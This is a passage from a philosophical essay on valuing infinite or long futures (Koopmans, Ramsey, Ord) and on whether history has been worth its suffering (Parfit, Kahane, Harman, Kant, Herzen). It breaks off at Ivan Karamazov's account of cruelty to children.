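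A discussant in the *Study week* volume accepted the mathematics but thought the conclusion was a fallacy. The discussant said that if time has no beginning or end and the economy is stationary, an answer exists only if people don't discount the future at all, and by Koopmans's reasoning they would have no choice about how to weigh it.

The lack of a best option doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. There is no largest whole number, but 7 is still larger than 5. Likewise, each date for the splurge may be better than the one before. We have to give up the idea that a society should always choose the best available option, since here there isn't one. Koopmans thought the problem was too unfamiliar for anyone to settle on a principle before seeing where it led.

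### Using a little at a time

The obvious reply is that a society needn't choose between using everything and using nothing. It could use a fraction *c* of its stock each period and let the rest double. If we count the first period as period 0, the stock at period *t* is (2(1 − *c*))^*t*, and the amount used is

*c*(2(1 − *c*))^*t*.

A society that uses half its stock each period gets 0.5 units for ever. One that uses 25 per cent starts with only 0.25, but its stock grows by half each period. Using 10 per cent gives even less at first and grows by 80 per cent:

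| Period | Using 25% | Using 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 2.85 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 14.42 | 35.70 |

From period 6, the society that uses 10 per cent gets more every period. Its running total moves ahead one period later, so by the overtaking rule it has the better plan.

But using 1 per cent is better still. It yields only 0.01 units at first and doesn't pass the 10 per cent plan until period 25, but then it stays ahead for ever. The smaller of any two fractions above zero eventually overtakes the larger, because it leaves more of the stock to double, which makes its yield grow faster. So there is no best fraction above zero, and zero is the worst plan of all because the society never uses anything.

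The Growing Future has a similar problem. If a civilisation keeps investing a little more in its future powers, each increase can count as an improvement under the overtaking rule, even as the share that anyone uses shrinks towards nothing. Almost any society should invest something, but it is a mistake to treat the larger later amount as decisive every time the society chooses how much to invest.

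### Diminishing value and the risk of extinction

We can get a definite answer by changing two assumptions. First, let the value of a period be the natural logarithm of the amount used. Each doubling of use then adds the same value, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from a million to two million. This resembles the finding about income and reported wellbeing that Cowen cites. Second, suppose that after each period the society survives with probability *d*, and that no value is produced once it is gone.

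The chance that the society still exists in period *t* is *d*^*t*. If it does, the value of that period is ln *c* + *t* ln(2(1 − *c*)). The expected total is the sum of *d*^*t* × [ln *c* + *t* ln(2(1 − *c*))] over all periods. Since the *d*^*t* add up to 1/(1 − *d*) and the *td*^*t* add up to *d*/(1 − *d*)², this comes to

ln *c*/(1 − *d*) + *d* ln(2(1 − *c*))/(1 − *d*)².

To find the best *c*, we set the derivative to zero and multiply through by 1 − *d*:

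1/*c* = *d*/[(1 − *d*)(1 − *c*)].

Cross-multiplying gives (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*) = *cd*, which simplifies to

*c* = 1 − *d*.

The expected total curves downwards everywhere, so this is a maximum. A society with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period should use 10 per cent of its stock, and one with a 99 per cent chance should use 1 per cent.

The stock's growth rate doesn't change how the plans rank. If the stock tripled each period instead of doubling, the 2 in the formula would become a 3, which would add the same amount to every plan's value. Faster growth makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes later people richer, so extra use benefits them less. With a logarithm, these two effects cancel exactly.

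Neither assumption is enough by itself. If value is the amount used and the chance of survival is 90 per cent each period, the expected amount from using everything at time *t* is 1.8^*t*, which still rises for ever. If the chance of survival were below one half, waiting would lower the expected amount, and the society should use everything at once. If value is logarithmic but the society is certain to survive, using a smaller fraction still gives faster growth, and its lead in value over that of a larger fraction increases each period without limit.

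The answer therefore depends on assuming that the danger never goes away. If humanity could keep cutting its risks fast enough, as Ord hopes, it would have a good chance of surviving forever. The expected total would then no longer settle on a finite number, and smaller fractions would overtake larger ones again. So the answer fails in the kind of future that people who share Parfit's hope most want.

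Using the logarithm also means making assumptions about value. Using nothing counts as infinitely bad, and using less than 1 unit has a negative value, though the lives it supports might be worth living. We can add a constant to the value of every period without changing the best fraction, as long as the fraction doesn't affect the society's chance of survival. If it does, for instance because the society could use some of the stock to protect itself against plagues, we would have to decide how good an ordinary period is compared with extinction.

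### Bliss and other ceilings

In 1928, the British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey found a way to avoid infinite totals without giving less weight to later people. He assumed a state of *bliss*, the highest level of enjoyment a society can attain. Koopmans describes it as the point where consumers have all the goods they could want or extra capital no longer produces anything, whichever comes first. Ramsey then compared histories by how far they fall short of bliss in each period. If a society approaches bliss fast enough, its shortfalls add up to a finite total, and the best history is the one with the smallest total.

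Suppose bliss is worth 100 a period. One society has periods worth 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, so its shortfall from bliss starts at 50 and halves each period. These shortfalls add up to 100. Another society starts at 40, but its shortfall shrinks by two thirds each period, so the total is only 90. The second society is better overall, though its first generation is worse off.

A third society that stays at 99 for ever has an infinite total shortfall, so Ramsey's method ranks it below both of the others. Overtaking gives the same result. The third society is better off than the first for six periods and slightly worse off for ever after, so its running total falls behind after about a hundred periods. Under both methods, a barely noticeable loss that never ends outweighs a large early gain.

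If enjoyment has a ceiling, there is a best plan for using the doubling stock. Suppose value equals the amount the society uses each period, up to 1 unit, and using more adds nothing. The society should then use nothing in the first period, so that its stock doubles from 1 to 2. In every later period it can use 1 unit and let the other double back to 2. This plan falls short of the ceiling by 1 unit in total, and no other plan has a smaller shortfall.

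It matters here that the society can reach the ceiling. If EverBetter Wine scored 99 on its hundredth day and 99.9 on its thousandth, and kept improving without ever reaching 100, there would still be no best day to drink it. But the owner could pick the thousandth evening knowing she would give up at most a tenth of a point. With the doubling stock, whoever stops could always have had twice as much by waiting for one more doubling. So an unreachable ceiling makes some choices good enough, even though none is best.

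Shiell's alternative repair is to allow only histories in which consumption never falls. This rules out splurges, since people have to cut back after them, and so removes the reason to save for one. He describes the rule as a contract between generations, in which early ones save and later ones take no more than the *golden rule* level, the highest consumption per person that the society can keep up indefinitely. He accepts that more is then no longer always better. The repair also relies on capital becoming less productive as the society gets more of it, because otherwise there would be no highest level to keep up. The doubling stock has no such level. A society can use 10 per cent of it, or 1 per cent, without ever having to cut back, so the smaller fractions still overtake the larger ones.

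Ramsey's method suits the Steady Future fairly well, since its people already have most of what they want. It is much harder to apply to Parfit's hope, because if the successors may achieve goods that nobody alive can imagine, nobody can say what the upper limit on value is or whether there is one.

### The area under the curve

Ord avoids infinite totals by considering only histories that end, however late. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height *v*(*t*) is the value of humanity at time *t*, for example in units per year. If the future ends at time *τ*, its total value is the area under the curve up to that point, which is the average height multiplied by the length:

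*V* = ∫₀^*τ* *v*(*t*) d*t* = *v̄τ*.

A future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good if its average value per year is the same. Ord doesn't discount value merely because it comes later.

He assumes that we can add up value, at least roughly, and that each bit of it belongs to a particular time. The second assumption means that a history that gets better is worth exactly as much as the same history in reverse, so anyone who thinks improvement has value of its own can't use the curve as it stands. Anyone who thinks that extra people add less and less value once enough people have lived can't use it either, because the value of a century would then depend on how many people had lived in other centuries.

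Other writers have drawn similar graphs with technological capacity on the vertical axis. We could draw that graph for the Growing Future, because we know its powers rise every century. To draw Ord's curve, we would also need to know what the successors do with those powers and whose value the curve includes. One commenter on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* objects to the word "humanity" and suggests "sentientkind". The choice matters if our successors aren't human, because it could determine whether the curve continues or stops when they take over.

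Ord's summary of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes four idealised ways to change the curve. An *advancement* shifts it left, so everything happens earlier. A *speed-up* squeezes it sideways, so progress is faster from then on. A *gain* lifts the whole curve by a fixed amount, and an *enhancement* raises it by a fixed percentage.

A future might last five centuries, worth 1, 4, 7, 9 and 10 respectively, for a total of 31. If it lasted longer, each further century would be worth 10.

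| Change | Total if the end stays where it was | Total if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by one century | 40 | 30 |
| Speed-up to double the rate | 40.5 | 15.5 |
| Gain of 1 per century | 36 | does not apply |
| Enhancement of 10 per cent | 34.1 | does not apply |

If the end comes at a fixed date, say because a star will burn out, advancing progress by a century replaces the century worth 1 with an extra century worth 10, which adds 9. But Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, by Ord, argues that progress may bring the end forward as well. It gives the example of a technology like nuclear weapons, but more destructive and easier to get, that causes extinction soon after its discovery. If all progress happens a century earlier, so does that discovery. The centuries are then worth 4, 7, 9 and 10. Together they are worth 9 more than the centuries that would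 have occupied the same dates, but history loses a final century worth 10, for a net loss of 1. Doubling the speed of progress does much more damage, because people pass through every stage in half the time.

Even with a fixed end, earlier progress may add little compared with other changes. Suppose the future lasts a million years, and its value soon rises from 1 unit a year to 10 and stays there, so the total is about 10 million. An advancement of one year replaces a year worth 1 unit with a year worth 10, which adds 9 units. A permanent gain of 1 unit a year adds a million, and an enhancement of 1 per cent adds about 100,000. Making the future longer increases the value of the last two changes, but not of the advancement. In the Steady Future the curve is flat, so an advancement would add nothing.

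An advancement may not last, either. Koopmans thought it conceivable that faster discovery now would mean slower progress later, as people came closer to knowing everything useful. If so, the original curve would gradually catch up with the new one, and the extra value would stop accumulating.

Ord concludes that the case for advancing progress depends heavily on how humanity ends, and that our ignorance of this undermines the case. The figures above only partly support this conclusion. If the two models are equally likely, the one-year advancement has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4 units, which is still positive. If the end comes forward by exactly as much as everything else, humanity loses, on balance, only a year at today's low level. A stronger reason for caution is that progress might make extinction more likely as well as earlier. An extra one-in-a-million chance of losing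 the whole future lowers expected value by about 10 units, more than the 9 units the advancement adds if the end is fixed.

Someone could defend bringing progress forward by discounting later value, so that losses at the end of history hardly count. *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?* quotes Ord's reply that this would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". He would rather advance some kinds of progress relative to others. Bringing every discovery in biology forward by ten years might achieve little, but learning to stop a new plague ten years before anyone learned to make one could make a great deal of difference.

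## What it means for a history or a goal to have been worth it

Someone who trains for five years to win an Olympic medal and then comes fourth may wonder whether it was worth it. She could be asking whether it was sensible to try, given her chances when she started, whether her life has gone better than if she had become a dentist, or how she feels about those years now. Whether human history has been worth it is ambiguous in the same way, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

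### A single goal

A goal is worth pursuing if the chance of success times its value, plus the value of the pursuit, minus the cost, is at least as great as the value of the best alternative:

*pV* + *A* − *C* ≥ *B*.

Here *p* is the probability of success, *V* is the value of succeeding, *A* is the value of the activity, *C* is its burden and *B* is the value of the best alternative. Suppose the athlete has a 0.1 chance of a medal worth 100 to her, the burden of training is 30, and her best alternative is worth 0. The chance of a medal is worth only 10, so the training itself must be worth at least 20. If she got nothing out of training, the medal would have to be worth at least 300. If the medal were worth 100 but her best alternative were a career in dentistry worth 15, the training would have to be worth at least 35.

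If the training is worth exactly 20, winning a medal leaves her 90 better off than doing nothing, and failing leaves her 10 worse off. Nine times in ten she will end up worse off for having tried, even though it was reasonable to try. Conversely, a man who bets his house on a horse and wins ends up better off, even though the bet wasn't worth making.

The sacrifices she has already made don't affect whether she should go on. Suppose she gets nothing out of the training itself, so she should never have started, but she has now given up 25 of the 30. Giving up another 5 would get her a 0.1 chance of something worth 100, which has an expected value of 10, so she should carry on even though she shouldn't have started. Mogensen similarly distinguishes the value of all human history from the value of continuing it.

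When nobody knows how valuable success would be, we can still work out how valuable it would have to be for the goal to be worth pursuing. The threshold is (*B* + *C* − *A*)/*p*, where *A* is the value of the pursuit itself, *B* the value of the alternative, *C* the cost and *p* the probability of success. If *A* is 5, *B* is 0 and *C* is 30, success must be worth at least 250 when *p* is 0.1, and at least 25,000 when *p* is 0.001. People working towards a good they can't imagine could do this calculation, but they still wouldn't know whether the good was that valuable.

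Nobody chose human history the way the athlete chose to train, so nobody weighed its chances beforehand. We can still ask whether it was better than nothing, and whether it was better than what could have happened instead.

### The balance condition

The British philosopher Bernard Williams found the question "whether it has all been worth it" in Nietzsche, who refused to forget that everything he valued had required suffering. Anyone who admires art or nobility of character, and is honest about the horrors that helped produce them, therefore has to face that question. Kahane's *Was Evolution Worth It?* quotes the passage, which comes from Williams's introduction to *The Gay Science*.

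For Parfit, human history has been worth it if the total good in it outweighs the horrors and the suffering (the *balance condition*). To keep the future out of the calculation, he imagined that an asteroid was about to end human history and asked whether it would have been better if no human beings had ever existed. He was inclined to think that there had been more happiness than suffering. But as Knutsson (2016) points out, Parfit was only "weakly inclined" to believe that the past had been worth it, and added that this might be wishful thinking.

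Nietzsche wrote that nobody can evaluate the total value of the world, and he found philosophical pessimism comical. In *The Gay Science* he asks instead whether you could want everything to happen again, over and over, with all its cruelty and triviality. This test is mostly about the person who takes it, because someone could say yes to a world that contained more bad than good, and a more sensitive person could say no to a much better one.

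More fundamentally, Nietzsche rejected Parfit's claim that suffering is bad in itself, according to *Attitudes to suffering*. *Nietzsche's perspectives on suffering* interprets him as thinking that whether an instance of suffering is good, bad or neither depends on its relations to other events and attitudes. If so, we can't count all suffering as negative when we add up value. This view has some appeal when a poet makes something of her grief, but we can also explain that case by saying that the grief was bad and the poem was good. And it is hard to believe that the pain of a gazelle being eaten alive is neutral until we know its context.

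### Why a positive balance isn't enough

Kahane thinks that Parfit and Williams had different conditions in mind. Suppose a town opens a hospital in the same year that the mayor's thugs beat up fifty of his critics. The year may have been good on balance, but the beatings didn't help bring about the hospital, and nobody would say they had been worth it. Even if the world was good on balance in 1944, something terrible was happening that didn't have to happen.

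He therefore adds what we can call the *necessity condition*, that a history was worth it only if comparable good could not realistically have been had without comparable bad. A history with 100 units of good and 60 of bad has a balance of +40 whatever the alternatives were. It meets the necessity condition if the only realistic histories without the bad had 10 units of good, but fails it if a history with 95 units of good and 5 of bad was realistic. The balance condition is still needed, because a history with 60 units of good and 100 of bad would not have been worth it even if all the bad was necessary for the good.

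The necessity condition doesn't require a history to be the best possible one. There may have been a realistic history with the same suffering and twice as much good. We could wish for the extra good, but its absence wouldn't show that the suffering had been pointless.

A lot depends on which alternatives count as realistic. Someone who just misses her train feels regret because she could so easily have caught it. But Kahane remarks in *History and Persons* that it would be bizarre to be full of regret that the Allies never kidnapped Hitler and replaced him with Charlie Chaplin. Most cases are less clear. Kahane says that without the slaves in the silver mines of Laurion, there would have been no Parthenon and no Socrates. But the condition is about *comparable* good. Another philosopher might have done as well as Socrates, and free men can also mine silver. If Athens could realistically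 have paid its miners and still flourished, its slavery was not a necessary evil, even though great things came out of it.

### The deficit before humans

Parfit asked about human history, but sentient animals had been suffering for hundreds of millions of years before it began. Kahane argues that this probably left the world with a huge deficit:

1. Most species produce far more young than can survive. Among many lizards, amphibians and fish, more than 90 per cent die early.
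2. They die of hunger, disease, cold or predators, often within days of birth, before they have had much chance to enjoy anything.
3. Evolution has done little to make dying less painful, because an animal's pain as it dies makes no difference to how many offspring it leaves.
4. So most sentient animals have had lives that were worse than nothing, and the history of animal life is probably bad on balance.

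He calls the last claim, about the whole history, *Evolutionary Pessimism*. It doesn't follow from the number of bad lives alone, because an animal that lives for a minute can suffer for only a minute, and the few that grow up might enjoy themselves enough to make up for the rest. He thinks this is unlikely, since those that die young far outnumber the survivors, and the survivors also face hunger and disease. Mass extinctions make things worse. The one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out about 76 per cent of species.

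The argument is weakest on which animals can suffer. Kahane says the case would be nearly conclusive if fish are sentient, because fish have so many young. But most of those young die as eggs or tiny larvae, and fish that can feel pain as adults may not be able to when they hatch. If the larvae feel nothing, most of the deaths in the first step add nothing to the deficit.

Suppose the deficit is real. Kahane puts the number of animals that have suffered in the quadrillions, and perhaps the quintillions. Say there were 10 quadrillion, and that their lives were worth −0.001 each on average, where a good human life is worth 1. The deficit is then 10 trillion. If 100 billion people have lived so far, and all their lives were good, they have made up 1 per cent of it. The Steady Future, with ten billion people living a hundred years each, would make up the whole deficit in 100,000 years. But nobody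 knows whether the average animal's life was worth closer to −0.001 or −0.1. If it was worth −0.1, the deficit is a quadrillion, and even a million years of the Steady Future would make up only a tenth of it.

The deficit would shrink much faster if the higher human goods, such as knowledge, art and deep relationships, were worth far more than pleasure. In the most extreme version of this view, any amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of pain, so the first handprint on a cave wall would have made up for hundreds of millions of years of agony. Kahane rightly finds this implausible, and observes that a screening of *La Dolce Vita* can't make a life of unremitting suffering worth living. If the higher goods are worth far more than pleasure, but not infinitely more, he doubts that there have been enough of them so far to make up for the suffering. He thinks the history of life on Earth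 up to now is probably bad on balance, and that nobody can say whether it will still be so when that history ends.

Someone might object that humans didn't cause the deficit and shouldn't have to make up for it. If humans had never evolved, the animals before them would have suffered just as much. This is a good objection if we are asking what difference humans have made, because their contribution could be positive even if the world remains bad on balance. But if we want to know whether it has *all* been worth it, we can't leave out most of the beings who suffered.

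### Whether evolution could have gone better

To apply the necessity condition, Kahane first asks whether things could have gone better for the animals that actually lived. Usually they couldn't have, at least not for many of them, because what helps one animal often harms another, as when a gazelle escapes and a lion goes hungry. Better weather would have changed when the gazelles mated, and the herd would soon have consisted of different gazelles, so the change would have helped only those alive when it happened. If most of these animals had lives worse than nothing, it would have been best for most of them never to exist. But if other animals had evolved in their place, those animals would have suffered instead. The only way to avoid this is what Kahane calls the *zero* option, in which sentient life never evolves.

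There is more room for improvement if it doesn't matter which animals exist. An asteroid might have missed the Earth, or evolution might have taken a gentler route. But a history's total value probably depends most on what its intelligent beings achieve and how long they last. The best realistic history may therefore be one that produced a kinder and cleverer species than ours, even if its evolution was bloodier.

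All of these histories involve vast suffering, because in a world without gods, evolution is the only known route to sentient life (leaving aside minds that form by chance). The choice is therefore between enormous suffering and a universe that contains nothing of value. Kahane concludes that if the good in our history outweighs the bad in the end, the animals' suffering will have been a necessary evil, and evolution will have been worth it. But he takes seriously the possibility that every realistic history with sentient life is worse than nothing.

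He admits this makes him uncomfortable. He asks whether we would accept billions of murders in a thousand-year Reich if they were the only route to a glorious future. He thinks it helps that most of the animals lived only briefly, which limits how much each suffered, but he still struggles with the question.

From an impartial standpoint, we needn't wish that evolution had never happened, but we should probably wish it had produced somebody better than us. But a person doesn't have to regret that her parents didn't have better children, and Kahane thinks we may similarly prefer the history that led to humans, because we owe nothing to a species that never existed.

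Kahane's conclusion depends on a decent chance that the total will be positive, which may not be enough. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole history will be worth +50 and a 90 per cent chance that it will be worth −20. Its expected value is 5 − 18 = −13, so anyone who goes by expected value should prefer the zero option. Kahane rejects that option only provisionally, but since nobody has to decide whether to start evolution, it would be more natural to leave the verdict open.

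Even if some enormous amount of suffering was necessary, it doesn't follow that the actual amount was. If a history with half the suffering and just as much good was realistically possible, evolution as it happened fails the necessity condition. Kahane allows for this, and is more confident that evolutionary suffering in general was a necessary evil than that the suffering on the particular path to humans was.

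### Being glad of what came from horrors

A woman who met her husband in a field hospital may be glad of every accident that brought them together and still think the war was not worth it. Her gladness comes from her love for him, which strangers don't share. Whether the war was worth it doesn't depend on whom she married.

Robert Adams and Saul Smilansky found a tension between being glad to be alive and regretting the events that led to our existence. Most people are glad to be alive and wish that the First World War had never happened. But the war affected who met whom and when they had children, so almost nobody alive today would exist without it. As Kahane explains, it makes no sense to prefer, all things considered, both a history with the war and a history without it.

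Adams defended this gladness. He thought that truly loving someone means being unconditionally glad that they exist. In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that we can't help affirming our own lives in this way, along with the projects and attachments that give them meaning. Smilansky concluded that we should wish that the great tragedies had never happened and that we, as a result, had never existed.

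Kahane agrees with Smilansky, because he finds it monstrous to think that the existence of "unremarkable us" made the Holocaust worth it. But he thinks we can still be glad in a conditional way. Given that these horrors happened, we can be glad of the later accidents that led to our being born. This seems right, and it fits how people feel about smaller losses. A widower can be very happy that he met his second wife, and really love her, without being at all glad that his first wife died.

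Adams also worried that if we wish away the First World War, we should presumably wish away the Black Death too, and without the Black Death, none of the soldiers who died in the trenches would have existed. Smilansky replied that history has a beginning, so the wishing has to stop somewhere. This answers the worry about a regress, but not Adams's more important point, that we regret the war for the sake of the people who suffered in it, and they would not benefit from a history in which they never existed.

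Kahane builds on this by contrasting two perspectives on the past. From an *impersonal* perspective, we prefer whichever realistic history contains the most value, whoever lives in it. From a *person-centred* perspective, we care about the people who actually lived and wish their lives had gone better. Suppose their lives were worth 1 each. In one alternative, the same people have lives worth 7, and in another, different people have lives worth 12. The second alternative is better impersonally, but someone grieving for the actual victims will wish for the first. Kahane compares removing evil by erasing its victims to "using a guillotine to stop a headache".

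From the person-centred perspective, each of the great horrors may have been avoidable for the sake of its own victims, but no realistic history would have spared the victims of all of them. If the Black Death had never reached Europe, for example, things would have gone better for the people alive at the time. But that change would have come too late to help anyone who had suffered earlier, and almost none of the people born long afterwards would have existed to benefit from it.

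Kahane thinks we can't do without the impersonal perspective entirely. Someone who cared only about actual people would wish for a history that was slightly better for those people but then led to centuries of misery for people who never existed. He suggests that we have a reason not to wish miserable people into existence, but no matching reason to wish for happy ones. He leaves open how much weight this reason has against the claims of actual victims.

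He thinks the division affects our judgements of value as well as our feelings, and that historians who ask whether an event was good therefore need to say which perspective they mean. But a ranking that favours actual people depends on which history one looks back from. If the Archduke had survived in 1914, other people would now be looking back, with no special reason to wish that we had existed. The person-centred perspective is therefore better at explaining what we should regret than at settling whether a whole history was worth it. We could consistently judge a history good on balance and still regret much of what happened in it, for the sake of its victims.

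### When people will be glad either way

If gladness about the past doesn't show that it was worth it, we should also be careful about relying on gladness we expect to feel later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a harmless example in which she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she saw that she should.

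She then imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. Surgery would let him hear well enough to live easily among hearing people. If they leave him deaf, his deafness will shape his character, friendships and interests, and they will love him as he is and be glad they didn't have him cured. It doesn't seem to follow that they shouldn't have him cured. If they choose the surgery, they will love the person he becomes and be glad of that choice instead. The same reasoning would support both curing him and not curing him, so it can't be right in both cases.

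Stevie's parents would be reasonable to be glad, and they would know all the facts. Harman sets aside cases like that of a drug that ruins people's lives while making them pleased they took it. Her example is more troubling than the pill that makes everyone love war, because the problem arises even if nobody has bad values.

One might defend the reasoning with a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it and won't be in a worse position to judge then. But the parents' later preference comes from love for a particular person, as in Velleman's case of the fourteen-year-old mother, so they don't have the same reason for it beforehand. In the cinema case, by contrast, Harman's expected gladness was useful because it depended on her choice, and she would have regretted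 going to the film.

Successors who approve of whatever produced them are in much the same position as Stevie's parents. People in the Steady Future and people in the Growing Future would probably all be glad that their ancestors acted as they did, and both groups could be reasonable. So someone choosing between the two futures can't learn much from the fact that the people in one of them will be glad of her choice.

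Our successors' approval of their history might still be weak evidence that their lives are good. Suppose successors with good lives would approve 95 per cent of the time, and those with poor lives would approve 90 per cent of the time because whoever shaped them wanted them to be content. If we first thought good and poor lives equally likely, learning that they approve would raise the chance of good lives only from 50 to about 51 per cent, while learning that they disapprove would lower it to about 33 per cent. So their regret would deserve much more attention than their gratitude.

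Some of those who would have objected to a history may also be missing from the generations that judge it. Knutsson notes that evolution selects against the view that having children is wrong, because people who hold it leave fewer descendants. Future generations would therefore probably reject this view whether or not it was correct. The people and animals who died along the way can't give an opinion either.

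Parfit hoped for *reasons* to be glad, not merely for gladness. A population engineered to be grateful would not fulfil this hope unless it had something good to be grateful for.

### When the verdict can be given

A football team can lead at half-time and still lose. The loss doesn't change the fact that the team led at half-time, but that lead was never the result of the match. Similarly, whether history has been worth it so far is a separate question from whether history as a whole will have been worth it.

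In principle, we could judge now whether the past has been worth it in itself, as Parfit did by imagining the asteroid. Little that happens later can change the answer, since future happiness doesn't remove past pain. There may be exceptions. If scientists spend two centuries working towards a cure and somebody finds it in the third, we might think their early work was a greater achievement than if everyone had given up.

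Whether history has been good on balance can change for as long as history continues. Suppose the value of everything up to now is −100, the next million years add 150, and a final catastrophe subtracts 80. The running total goes from −100 to +50 and then to −30. People living just before the catastrophe would be right to say that history had been good on balance so far, but wrong to say that it would be good on balance as a whole.

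Whether an event was necessary for something good can also depend on what happens much later. A famine that led to nothing good for three hundred years might turn out to have been needed for something wonderful in the fourth century after it. Historians might also discover that people could have had the wonderful thing without the famine, but that discovery would change only our knowledge of the facts.

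In a history that never ends, the total might keep crossing zero forever, and then there would be no final verdict on its balance. If the total rose above zero and stayed above it, we could call the history better than nothing by the overtaking rule, even though it has no last day. But nobody living in that history could tell from the total so far that it would never fall below zero again.

Parfit thought we could decide what to do without knowing whether history has been worth it, since even a terrible past is no reason to give up a good future. He suggested that it may be enough to ask whether the near future will be worth it, because we can leave later questions to our descendants. He thought we should go on even if the near future looked bleak, partly because the further future might be worth it. The earliest pessimists, such as Buddha and some of the ancient Greeks, could reasonably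 assume that human life would always be much the same. Parfit argued that this assumption has not been reasonable since the discovery of anaesthetics.

Knutsson objects that by going on, we also risk a future far worse than nothing, such as one under a tyrannical world government. Suppose the near future is worth +5, but continuing brings a 10 per cent chance of a later future worth −100, and otherwise the later future is worth 0. The expected value of continuing is then −5. Leaving the choice to our descendants doesn't remove this risk, for the reason Oswald-Drummond gave about option value. Knutsson takes the risk to support his view that the future has negative expected value. But adding a separate 10 per cent chance of a later future worth +200 raises the expected value to +15, so neither the possibility of a terrible future nor that of a wonderful one can settle the matter by itself.

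## Whether later good can justify what earlier people paid

Suppose a young woman works nights in a warehouse for five years to pay for medical school. The lost sleep lowers her wellbeing by 10 units, and her career later raises it by 50. Now suppose she works the same nights, but her wages pay the fees of a student she never meets, and he gets the career and its 50 units. The net gain is 40 units in both cases, but in the second she ends up 10 units worse off because the benefit goes to him.

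Later good *outweighs* a loss if it is greater than the loss, no matter who receives it. It *compensates* the person who bore the loss only if she receives enough of it to be at least as well off as she would have been without the loss. The balance condition requires only that later good outweigh the losses, so a history could meet it even if nobody who suffered ever got anything in return.

Compensating someone for a loss isn't enough to justify imposing it. If a stranger breaks a woman's arm and then sends her a million pounds, he still had no right to break it, even though she may end up better off. Compensation isn't always necessary either. We would admire the warehouse worker if she freely chose to pay the student's fees, but if an official took her wages, we would ask what right he had to them. Some people in the past chose to give things up for later generations, but slaves and conscripts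 had no choice.

### Kant's building

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant finds it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, working on a building that only the last generation will have the good fortune to live in. He explains that humans have no horns or claws, only hands and reason, so they have to make everything for themselves. Reason improves through trial and practice, and one person would have to live an enormously long time to learn to use it fully. Since lives are short, each generation has to pass on what it has learned. Kant calls this arrangement puzzling but necessary, if the members of a rational species die and only the species can perfect its abilities.

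Earlier generations endured war as well as toil. Kant thinks that vanity, greed and the love of power drive people to develop talents that would have stayed hidden in a peaceful life as shepherds, and that the misery of war will eventually force states into a league. So people who died in those wars also helped to create what later generations will enjoy, though they never meant to.

At most, this shows that the suffering was necessary for the result. Even that depends on Kant's assumption that nature does nothing in vain, which is hard to accept now that we can explain claws and hands by natural selection. Explaining why somebody had to suffer also doesn't give those who did anything in return. Kant does mention one possible consolation, that we can't be indifferent even to the most remote age of our species if we can be sure it will come. A mason may get real satisfaction from working on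 a cathedral he won't live to see finished, but a future league of nations doesn't console a conscript who dies for a king's vanity and has never heard of it.

Kant's comparison makes some early generations look worse off than they were. People who cleared a field ate what grew there, and whoever told the first stories presumably enjoyed them. Earlier people sacrificed for posterity only where they could have lived better by doing less for it.

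### Herzen's barge

The Russian socialist Alexander Herzen wrote *From the Other Shore* about the failed French revolution of 1848. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, a speaker asks whether people alive today should be caryatids, the carved women used as columns in Greek temples, holding up a floor for others to dance on someday. Or should they be galley slaves, knee-deep in mud, dragging a barge whose flag promises progress in the future? He says that "a goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception". He thinks a goal must be nearer, and should at least include the labourer's wage or some pleasure in the work.

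This complaint is more serious for a process that never ends than for Kant's building, which a later generation will live in. Suppose each generation makes better tools and leaves them to the next, which uses them only to make better tools still. A last generation can use its tools to make something it enjoys, but if there is no last generation, every generation is a means to the next and none enjoys the result.

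But endlessness does this only if people pass everything on. Suppose instead that each generation gives up 10 units of wellbeing, and the next receives 15 as a result. The first generation loses 10, but every later one comes out 5 ahead. Those later generations have little to complain about, even though the process never stops. The Growing Future could be like either of these cases, since its description leaves open whether the successors enjoy their growing powers or only invest them.

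The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who made Herzen's passage famous among English readers, added that we can be sure only of the sacrifice, because we may never reach the ideal. According to *Isaiah Berlin, Alexander Herzen, and the Pursuit of the Ideal*, from Wolfson College, Oxford, he thought the error Herzen warned against had made the twentieth century the most terrible in Western history. Uncertainty alone isn't a decisive objection, since parents who save for a child's education can't be sure she will want one. But the parents will eventually find out, whereas people can never check whether they have reached an infinitely remote goal, so whoever promised it can keep asking for more sacrifice.

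It is doubtful that Herzen opposed every sacrifice for the future. Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, calls *From the Other Shore* very contradictory and warns against identifying its realistic middle-aged speaker with Herzen. The blog post *The Invisible Future* (2025) goes further and argues that Berlin's reading of Herzen was nearly the opposite of the correct one. The speaker who objects to treating living people as caryatids also predicts, without much regret, that a revolution will sweep away the old world, the innocent along with the guilty. He says each phase of history "is an aim achieved, not a means", and asks whether the Roman patricians gained much by becoming Christians. He means that their way of life had its own value and disappeared without compensation. So someone can believe that every generation is an end in itself and still accept that some will be destroyed. To rule that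 out, we need a further claim about what people may do to one another.

Herzen also admits that he can't describe the socialism he hopes for, and points out that Columbus would never have sailed if he had insisted on knowing where he was going. *The Invisible Future* replies that if we can't describe a destination, we can't tell whether we are getting closer to it, and that nobody has the right to demand sacrifices for such a goal. This is a good objection to anyone who would impose hardship today for goods we can't imagine. It has little force against Parfit's own proposals, because he wants rich people to give some of what they inherit or earn to people who are poor now, and the risks he wants to reduce threaten people now alive as well as their successors.

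### Ivan's ticket

In *Rebellion*, a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about cruelty to children. An eight-year-old serf boy throws a stone and hurts a general's favourite hound, and the general has his dogs tear the boy to pieces in front of his mother. A five-year-old girl cries to God from a freezing outhouse where her parents have locked her for the night.

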